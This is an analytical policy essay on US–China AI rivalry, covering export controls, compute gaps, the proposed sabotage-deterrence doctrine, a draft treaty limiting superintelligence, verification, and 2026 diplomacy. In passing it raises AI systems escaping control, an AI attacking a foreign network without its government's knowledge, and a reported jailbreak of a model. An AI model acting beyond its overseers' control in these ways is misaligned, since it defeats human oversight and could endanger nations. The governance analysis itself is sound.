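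Memory is currently the main obstacle to Huawei's chip production. Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of it from stockpiles or smuggling. Epoch expects those stocks to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China produced for it that year, its output would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

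By 2028 Chinese factories should be making more memory, and the weakness of each chip will start to matter more. Without EUV machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Huawei plans to get round this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip with stacked layers is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack more advanced layers.

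This assumption looks safe for the next few years, in large part because of the limits on equipment and memory. A lithography machine is harder to smuggle than a chip because it is the size of a bus and needs regular servicing. The best sign that the assumption is failing would be a Chinese EUV machine making chips in volume. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype, though it had not yet produced working chips.

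### A small gap in models and a large gap in compute

Chinese models are not far behind. Raschka put the gap at about three months. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October.

The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. Even the trend can differ between measures. That study found the smallest gap around January 2025, while *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different index, found the widest gap, almost ten months, in December 2024.

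The gap in compute is much wider. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate is based on the site's power capacity, inferred from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and on which Huawei chips could be inside. That is about 7 per cent (range 3 to 12 per cent) of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took 90 days on all of Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at Horinger.

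By March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, the main type at Horinger. On Cottier and Bye's figures, all of them together would have less computing power than Colossus 2. This total is a useful check because China could spread its chips over many smaller sites, so a single site might be unrepresentative.

Part of the explanation is that the two gaps use different units. A model gap is a length of time and a compute gap is a ratio. If a follower has 1/*R* of the leader's compute, and compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then the follower has what the leader had this many years ago:

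lag = log *R* / log *g*

The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a 14-fold gap in compute amounts to a lag of 2.2 years. Better methods shorten the lag because developers need less compute each year for the same result. If the compute they need falls by two-thirds each year, effective compute grows about tenfold a year and the lag falls to 14 months.

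That is still well above three to seven months, so something else must be helping Chinese developers. They have more compute than Huawei's output suggests, because they also use Nvidia chips bought legally, rented abroad or smuggled. American companies also need much of their compute for serving customers and running experiments, which leaves less for training any one model.

Chinese developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities independently. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. The committee wants tougher measures against China, so it may overstate the share, but distillation would explain why Chinese developers stay close behind without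 overtaking. Chip controls can't prevent distillation while American companies sell access to their models.

Finally, the real gap may be wider, because American labs have better models that they have not released, though some Chinese labs may too.

The shortage of compute may have a bigger effect on how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run. In September 2026, Huawei postponed the global rollout of its AI chips because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). This limits the spread of Chinese hardware more than that of Chinese models. Data centres full of American chips already run those models for customers (Bresnick, 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*).

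Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the model gap could still widen to nine months as the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. So far, though, a very large lead in compute has produced only a few months' lead in models.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes nearly all the chips behind the American lead in AI, and China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. American intelligence officials have said that Xi Jinping told his army to be able to invade by 2027, which does not mean he has decided to attack. In December 2025 Chinese forces practised blockading Taiwan's main ports. Even a 2 per cent annual chance of a war or blockade would mean a chance of about 18 per cent over ten years.

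A blockade of Taiwan could stop new supplies of advanced chips almost at once. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its best factories are still in Taiwan, as is much of the packaging that joins processors to memory. Chips already in data centres would keep working, but American compute would mostly stop growing, and companies planning to train much larger models would have to wait. At 2026 rates, Huawei would need about 26 years to match one year of Nvidia's output. China would produce chips faster in later years, unless the war damaged its factories, but the United States would probably stay ahead in compute for some time.

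Some analysts worry that the controls make a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely. If China can't buy TSMC's best chips, it loses less if a war destroys the factories, and it might even gain because the United States depends on them more. This is probably a small factor, because China still buys large numbers of less advanced chips from Taiwan, and losing them would be only a small part of the harm it would suffer in a war.

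### Whether the controls worked

Amodei argues that export controls have been a major reason for the American lead. IFP quotes the head of the Chinese lab DeepSeek as saying that money had never been the lab's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well the controls were working, although complaining about them might help to get them lifted.

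Some of the gap in compute between the US and China would exist even without export controls. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, told a House committee that Chinese labs are short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The two shortages are connected, because Alibaba might spend more if it could buy the chips it wanted.

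Critics say the controls pushed China to build its own industry. Chinese developers mostly preferred Nvidia, whose software is far more reliable, and the bans gave Huawei customers it might not have won otherwise. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that Chinese chips now run popular models and have begun to train some. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese companies had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei's dependence on foreign parts that year and its shortage of chips in 2026 suggest the claim was premature.

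China wanted its own chips long before the 2022 export controls. It set up a state fund for the industry in 2014, and when Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Unrestricted sales therefore probably would not have kept China dependent on Nvidia, but they would have left Huawei with fewer customers and less money for research.

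The controls probably widened the United States' lead in compute and also made China try harder to catch up. Which effect matters more depends largely on when superintelligence arrives. If it comes within the three to five years that Segal thought possible, Huawei will probably still be short of good chips. If it takes until the late 2030s, China may have its own supply, and the United States would no longer have much to withhold.

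## Deterring a rival's AI project by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. Export controls are meant to keep China behind, but the paper treats a very large lead as a danger in itself, because a country that expects a rival to dominate it may attack first. The three writers think states could turn this danger into a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate others through AI, because its rivals could see the project and disable it.

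### How the threat would work

If one country is about to build superintelligence, other states have a reason to stop it, because that country could use the system to dominate them or could lose control of it and put everyone in danger. They also have the means, since frontier AI depends on huge data centres full of scarce chips. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter version by the same three authors, uses the example of Beijing in the lead and Washington deciding how to respond.

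The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with almost no human help and design their own successors. A lead of a few months could then grow very quickly. States would respond in stages:

1. Spy on the project to find out how far it has got.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for example by spoiling training runs.
3. Attack its computers or power supply openly by cyber means.
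4. Strike the data centres physically.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Each stage gives the rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues expect something like this to happen anyway and want governments to make it more orderly. Governments would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate, keep data centres unfortified and far from cities, and develop ways to inspect them.

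Two other policies go with the threat. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into AI services. Competitiveness means using AI in the economy and the armed forces, and making more chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan. Nonproliferation can conflict with deterrence, because security that keeps out thieves also keeps out a rival's spies. Delaney (2025) suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that anyone who favours MAIM should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can still observe AI projects.

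### What it takes for granted

MAIM appears to need no trust and no shared values. Amodei's coalition fails if its leader stops being a democracy, whereas two dictatorships could deter each other by threatening sabotage. But the strategy has at least five load-bearing assumptions of its own:

- There are only a few rivals, with similar reach.
- AI projects are visible and easy to damage.
- Leaders believe that AI could be decisive.
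- Rivals share a rough idea of where the red lines are.
- They can control escalation once an attack begins.

Russia is a problem for the first assumption because it has many missiles but no leading AI developer. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

The assumption about leaders' beliefs does not clearly hold yet. Mazarr's early 2026 essay for RAND, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that American officials expect to stay ahead and that most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the people who matter already believe in it. A supporter might therefore try to make Beijing more worried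 about American superintelligence, an option Delaney lists. But by the logic of the security dilemma, Beijing might race harder instead.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work and check whether each holds for AI.

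| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A launch is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, with no agreed limit |
| Visible in time | Defenders can see missiles coming | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge what it can do |
| Known attacker | Usually obvious | Advanced AI could disguise who was responsible |
| Retaliation survives a first strike | Very likely | Unknown |
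| Retaliation succeeds | Very likely | Sabotage may fail or only cause delay |
| Weapons stay under control | They do nothing until someone launches them | AI systems might escape control |
| Both sides understand the rules | Yes | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. MAD threatens retaliation, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They are right about the third condition, because a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back, no matter who might carry it out.

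Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to deter sabotage, but the United States does. Its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would have to consider that form of retaliation before disabling an American data centre.

A formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why MAD was fairly stable. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the destruction the attacker suffers if it fails, and *I* the cost of attacking. A first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

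*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is at least about 12, but one with a 10 per cent chance needs a prize of 910. During the Cold War, submarines and other well-protected weapons kept the chance of success, *π*, close to zero, so no realistic prize could justify a strike. The loser of an AI race might be unable to retaliate against a country that already dominated it, so any deterrent has to work before that point. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, because it depends on first strikes being effective, whereas peace in the Cold War depended on their being futile.

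### Where to draw the line

AI systems take over research work gradually, so a country could approach full automation in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), written by David Abecassis for MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, adds that AI abilities tend to advance together. A model better at programming is probably better at AI research too, so a red line around research ability would also cover ordinary products. If states wait until AI research is fully automated, they may have only days or weeks to react.

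Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, the step from recursion to superintelligence takes months to years. They also argue that vague threats can work. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But everyone would recognise such an attack as hostile, whereas training a better model is normal business, so a rival may reasonably assume that a vague threat against it is a bluff.

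MIRI also finds the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out its threat. It could instead threaten a more visible target, such as unrelated industry, but that would be closer to blackmail than to self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying and add inspections later, so the early years could be the most dangerous, because states would have the least information then.

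### Hidden projects and partial damage

Large data centres are hard to hide, but satellite images like those Epoch AI used to study Huawei's Horinger site do not show what the chips are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that new algorithms can matter as much as chips and are much harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Even the White House learned of Fable's possible jailbreak from the head of Amazon, and a foreign government would normally know less.

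Even a successful attack may not achieve much. If someone spoils a training run, developers can return to a saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis knew of no tabletop exercise in which sabotage had stopped AI development, though it slowed both sides. A determined developer might also spread its work over many sites or move it underground.

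Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would be slow and expensive, and that a state spending money on bunkers has less for research. They also think a delay is worth having. In an earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that sabotage would deter anyone. Mazarr now writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The number of targets depends on the aim. Stopping one giant training run might mean disabling a few sites, but MAIM most needs to stop thousands of AIs doing research, which could run on almost any large group of chips.

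### When doubt leads to a strike

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival is close to dominance. The numbers here are only illustrative:

| | Rival is close | Rival is not close |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −100 | 0 |
| Strike | −30 | −30 |

Striking leads to a loss of 30 from retaliation and reduced trade, and we assume for now that it always works. Waiting has an expected loss of 100*p*, so the government should strike if *p* is above 30 per cent.

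It starts with *p* at 10 per cent and waits. Then its spies report that the rival is stockpiling chips. They would see this 80 per cent of the time if the rival were close and 20 per cent of the time if it were not, for instance because it was building an ordinary cloud service. The new probability is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31 per cent

The government strikes, although there is a 69 per cent chance that the alarm is false.

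An inspection could change the decision. If inspectors judge correctly nine times out of ten, whether the alarm is true or false, a clean result lowers the probability that it is true to about 5 per cent, and the government waits. Roughly two-thirds of such alarms would end this way.

A government has more reason to strike if it fears that its rival, also afraid, will strike first. Suppose the government also sees a 40 per cent chance that the rival will attack first, causing a loss of 50, and thinks that striking now would prevent this. This adds 20 to the expected loss from waiting and lowers the threshold for striking from 30 per cent to 10 per cent, the government's level of suspicion before its spies reported anything. The rival can make the same calculation. Rehman and colleagues warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

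Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is largely true, and their proposals for communication and inspection would help. But some of their other proposals lower the threshold for a strike. If a strike works with probability *q* and results in a loss of *C*, the government should strike when *p* is above *C*/(100*q*). Leaving data centres unprotected raises *q*, and building them far from cities lowers *C*. Both make the threat more believable but also easier to carry out by mistake. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends mostly on how good each side's information is.

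Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks less likely to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr would add mutual promises not to attack. In the example, if a strike has only a 50 per cent chance of working, the threshold rises from 30 to 60 per cent. The drawback is that no outsider could then stop a dangerous project.

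States have agreed to stay vulnerable before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that they would not undermine nuclear deterrence. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

The leading state could also try to remove the reason for an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines costly signals that a state will not use AI to dominate others, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its models follow. Aschenbrenner's promise to leave China alone has the same purpose. But a state that became dominant could later change those rules or break that promise.

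Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it will then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give the whole argument about a 25 per cent chance of holding. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and raising each to 80 per cent would roughly double the result, to 51 per cent.

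### Giving more states the deterrent

Only the United States and China hold the deterrent, so other states depend on them to notice a dangerous project and stop it. A proposed extension would give more states the power to intervene. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute into a few monitored sites and develop AI there. Its members could switch the chips off remotely if a large enough minority, perhaps 30 per cent, voted for it. As a last resort, states with suitable missiles could destroy a site, so the sites would be in remote places to limit casualties.

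The argument for this is that a country without a leading developer would no longer need a great power's permission to stop an AI project that threatened it. Two superpowers could not protect a project by agreeing to ignore it, and the organisation could not misuse its power unchecked. Members would also share the resulting technology, and later receive compute partly according to population and need. France and Britain could press for such a system because they have nuclear weapons and are on better terms with both Washington and Beijing than those two are with each other. They would announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kind of AI development might make them intervene.

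This replaces the assumption of a few similar rivals with an even more demanding one, that the United States and China would put most of their best chips under shared control. The plan also assumes France would know when to act because French engineers work in the leading American labs. The June order against Anthropic's models also covered the company's foreign staff, so France could lose that source of information just when it needed it.

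Having more holders also raises the chance of error. The voting rule guards against a hasty shutdown, but it does not stop a state from using missiles. If ten states could each strike alone, and each had a 1 per cent chance a year of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be nearly 10 per cent a year.

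## A US–China agreement to limit superintelligence

Threats of sabotage are most dangerous when each side has to guess what the other is building. A treaty could replace some of the guessing with inspections. The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under its 15 draft articles, the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to control it. Scher and colleagues think learning to control it could take decades. They concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, but want a text ready in case that changes.

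### Limits on training and research

The draft measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

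The ban would apply to training runs well below the frontier. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used about three times the compute limit to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded it. People could keep using those models but not improve them much. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

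A limit on compute would not work for long by itself, because better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and its developer would no longer need permission. The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and faster AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

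To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track who employs them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are crucial. But they accept that a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers, whom inspectors could not be confident of finding.

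### Finding the chips

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100s, or the equivalent, into a facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty without special permission.

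Inspectors would then have to tell permitted uses of the chips from banned ones. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of jobs to check that the operator had described them honestly. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require slow cables. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

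How much this protects against cheating depends on how many chips a country can hide. On MIRI's assumptions, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so

training time in seconds = training compute / (number of chips × 10¹⁵)

The table applies this to a run at the legal limit and to one 100 times larger.

| Hidden H100s | MIRI's view of how easy they are to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
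|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

Inspectors would have little chance of catching a training run just over the limit, but a much better chance of catching one 100 times larger, because it would need a very large site or a very long time. The treaty's safety therefore depends on the gap between the legal limit and the amount of compute that is dangerous. Nobody knows how big that gap is, and any progress in training methods would shrink it.

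A country that suspected a particular site could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled this part, is stricter, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A veto would at least be strong evidence of cheating, and both countries would keep spying on each other. MIRI also wants to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

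### Enforcement and withdrawal

Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or never joined. As a last resort, they could sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and other members would promise not to retaliate. A target outside the treaty would have made no such promise. Bombing a data centre in Russia would carry much the same risk of escalation as the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, though inspections would make members less likely to attack because of a false alarm.

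A member leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, then disable its large chip clusters or hand them over. Scher and colleagues found no clear precedent for such a demand. It is also hard to imagine anyone enforcing it against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggest that each country could install switches that could permanently disable the other's chips. That would make leaving less attractive, but it would also give each a weapon in a war over something else, such as Taiwan.

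### Lighter deals

Governments could agree on much less than this:

| Deal | What each side gives up | What the other side needs to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Shared red line, such as human control of nuclear weapons | One use of AI | Military procedures and software, which it can rarely see |
| Limit on frontier training | Better general-purpose models | Every large group of chips, and some research |

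If an AI system attacked a foreign network without its own government's knowledge, a hotline could let that government quickly explain what had happened, although the victim would still have to decide whether to believe it. Shared red lines are easiest to agree on when neither side wants to cross them anyway. This limits how much they achieve, though they can still help restrain a government that is later tempted to cross them.

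MIRI lists hotlines among the steps governments could take now, along with joint standards for testing whether downloadable models could help someone make biological weapons. It proposes beginning with transparency and working up to the full treaty. This order is reasonable, but the early steps do not ensure the later ones. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963 but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, by which time both had built many more.

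### What the treaty takes for granted

The treaty has four load-bearing assumptions.

**The treaty assumes that both governments will come to fear superintelligence more than each other.** Chinese leaders have nothing to gain from building it secretly if they think it would probably escape control, but they could gain enormously if they think it would obey them. The same is true of American leaders, so the treaty depends on whether both governments believe superintelligence can be controlled, which experts still dispute. MIRI's researchers argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade both governments to agree. But a leader who believed that figure might still race if he thought his rival would build superintelligence anyway.

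**The agreement assumes that each government can bind its companies and its successors.** The Chinese Communist Party has more direct control over companies than the US government does. An American ban on AI research would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy is constitutional.

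A later leader of either country could abandon the agreement. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, but presidents have withdrawn from arms control treaties without asking Congress. If each country had an independent 3 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both would still be members after 20 years would be 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30 per cent.

The agreement assumes that inspectors can detect cheating in time, which gets harder as models improve. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether chips are training a new model, but not whether an existing model is being secretly used for AI research. Scher and colleagues judged that models in August 2025 were not obviously good enough at research for this to matter. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now might need much closer monitoring of how they are used.

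A treaty would achieve little without both the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. But MIRI estimates that if those two stopped and nobody restrained the others, another country would catch up within a couple of years. The treaty would also need the cooperation of Taiwan's chip factories. Taiwan lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

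Other countries would have less say than they might expect, because the two-member council could amend the treaty for everyone, though MIRI allows for adding members. France or India might accept that in an emergency, but it would be odd for them to commit to it for decades.

### Three arms control precedents

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an ambitious attempt to control a new weapon before a rival had it. The American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should run all dangerous nuclear work, and that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards, so each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. Within six weeks of making the offer, the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific.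 The Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

Acting early doesn't help much if the leading country keeps its advantage until the end. MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem by holding both sides to the same limit from the start. The United States would give up more because it has much more compute. That makes the draft easier for China to accept but harder for Washington.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came at a better time, because the main powers all wanted to save money. They scrapped dozens of large warships listed by name in the treaty and fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. The powers then competed in building cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit. A treaty that capped compute but not research would similarly invite competition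 in research.

Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 under a fairly liberal government. In 1932 naval officers murdered the prime minister, and by 1934, when Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, the armed forces had far more influence over policy. The treaty could not keep Japan in once the government's aims had changed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much longer. It came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported it because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and neither had to give up its own. Its inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), was already more than ten years old at the time. The agency now monitors over 700 facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It developed stronger rules for finding undeclared sites after the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret Iraqi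 programme that inspectors had missed.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all have nuclear weapons. North Korea left the treaty and later tested a bomb, in 2006. Most people still consider the treaty a success, because the world can survive a few extra nuclear powers. MIRI's researchers believe the world could not survive even one superintelligence that nobody controls, so an AI treaty would need to work better than the most successful precedent, with much less time to learn from mistakes.

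### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. This is the clearest red line so far, but it was a political statement rather than a treaty and included no way to verify compliance.

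Shortly before President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). The summit produced a promise of "strategic stability", but Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that they meant different things by it. Fudan University (2026) was more positive, arguing that the meeting had helped make talks on AI more practical.

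Xi's visit to Washington in September produced something more definite. Trump resisted curbs on AI while Xi urged safeguards to keep it "under human control", The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. But the two governments published nearly identical promises to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", or "SI", Trump's preferred name for all AI. It said China had agreed to the name, but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI". The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not necessarily about superintelligence.

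Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum was still unsigned and was not specifically about AI.

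On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the new dialogue had started (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen eight days later. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but he did not define it.

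The next day Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would cover far more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. But the evidence for it is Bessent's own account, which The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) also relied on. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean anything from approving every strike to switching the system on.

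| Meeting | Published by both governments | Said by one side or reported by the press | Signed limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | No joint text | Complaints from each | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear decisions | – | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | "Strategic stability", with different meanings | – | None |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | The name "super intelligence" | None |
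| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No shared text on military AI | "Minimum guardrails"; humans in military decisions | None |

### Whether rivals with different regimes can cooperate

These meetings show that the two governments can cooperate on AI when they give up almost nothing. Talks that lapsed after Geneva have resumed under an American president who was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, as Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. This is some evidence that both governments see a shared danger, but weak evidence that they fear AI more than each other, because neither has given up any capability. The United States even tightened its limits on chip sales just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance.

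The Cold War is better evidence that countries with different political systems can make deals that require sacrifices. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles and missile defences, although Leonid Brezhnev's government showed no sign of becoming democratic. Each could count the other's launchers by satellite. They did not agree to intrusive inspections of missile sites until 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the Soviet system. An AI treaty would need intrusive inspections from the start, because satellites can't show what chips are doing.

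China accepts some foreign inspections, including regular visits to its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Letting Americans into its best data centres would be a much bigger step, and the US government would be just as reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors. Regime type probably matters mostly because it affects how easily each country could hide a project. American journalists, courts and employees are more likely to expose one than their Chinese counterparts, so the US would have more reason to worry about undetected violations, while China would be more concerned that the next American president might abandon the agreement.

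### Whether verification is good enough

Inspectors could start with fairly simple methods that nuclear inspectors already use, such as cameras, seals and surprise visits. Governments know where most very large data centres are, but counting the chips inside is harder. Epoch AI's highest figure for Huawei's Horinger site was about four times its lowest. Because so many chips are smuggled, even the US government does not know where many American chips have gone, and a Chinese declaration would have to include the smuggled ones.

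Remote checks are further off. Secure devices built into chips could report what the chips were doing without foreign inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that devices able to resist covert tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop, and they saw no significant progress in the following year. Until such devices exist, a treaty would need permanent on-site inspectors, and no agency has trained any.

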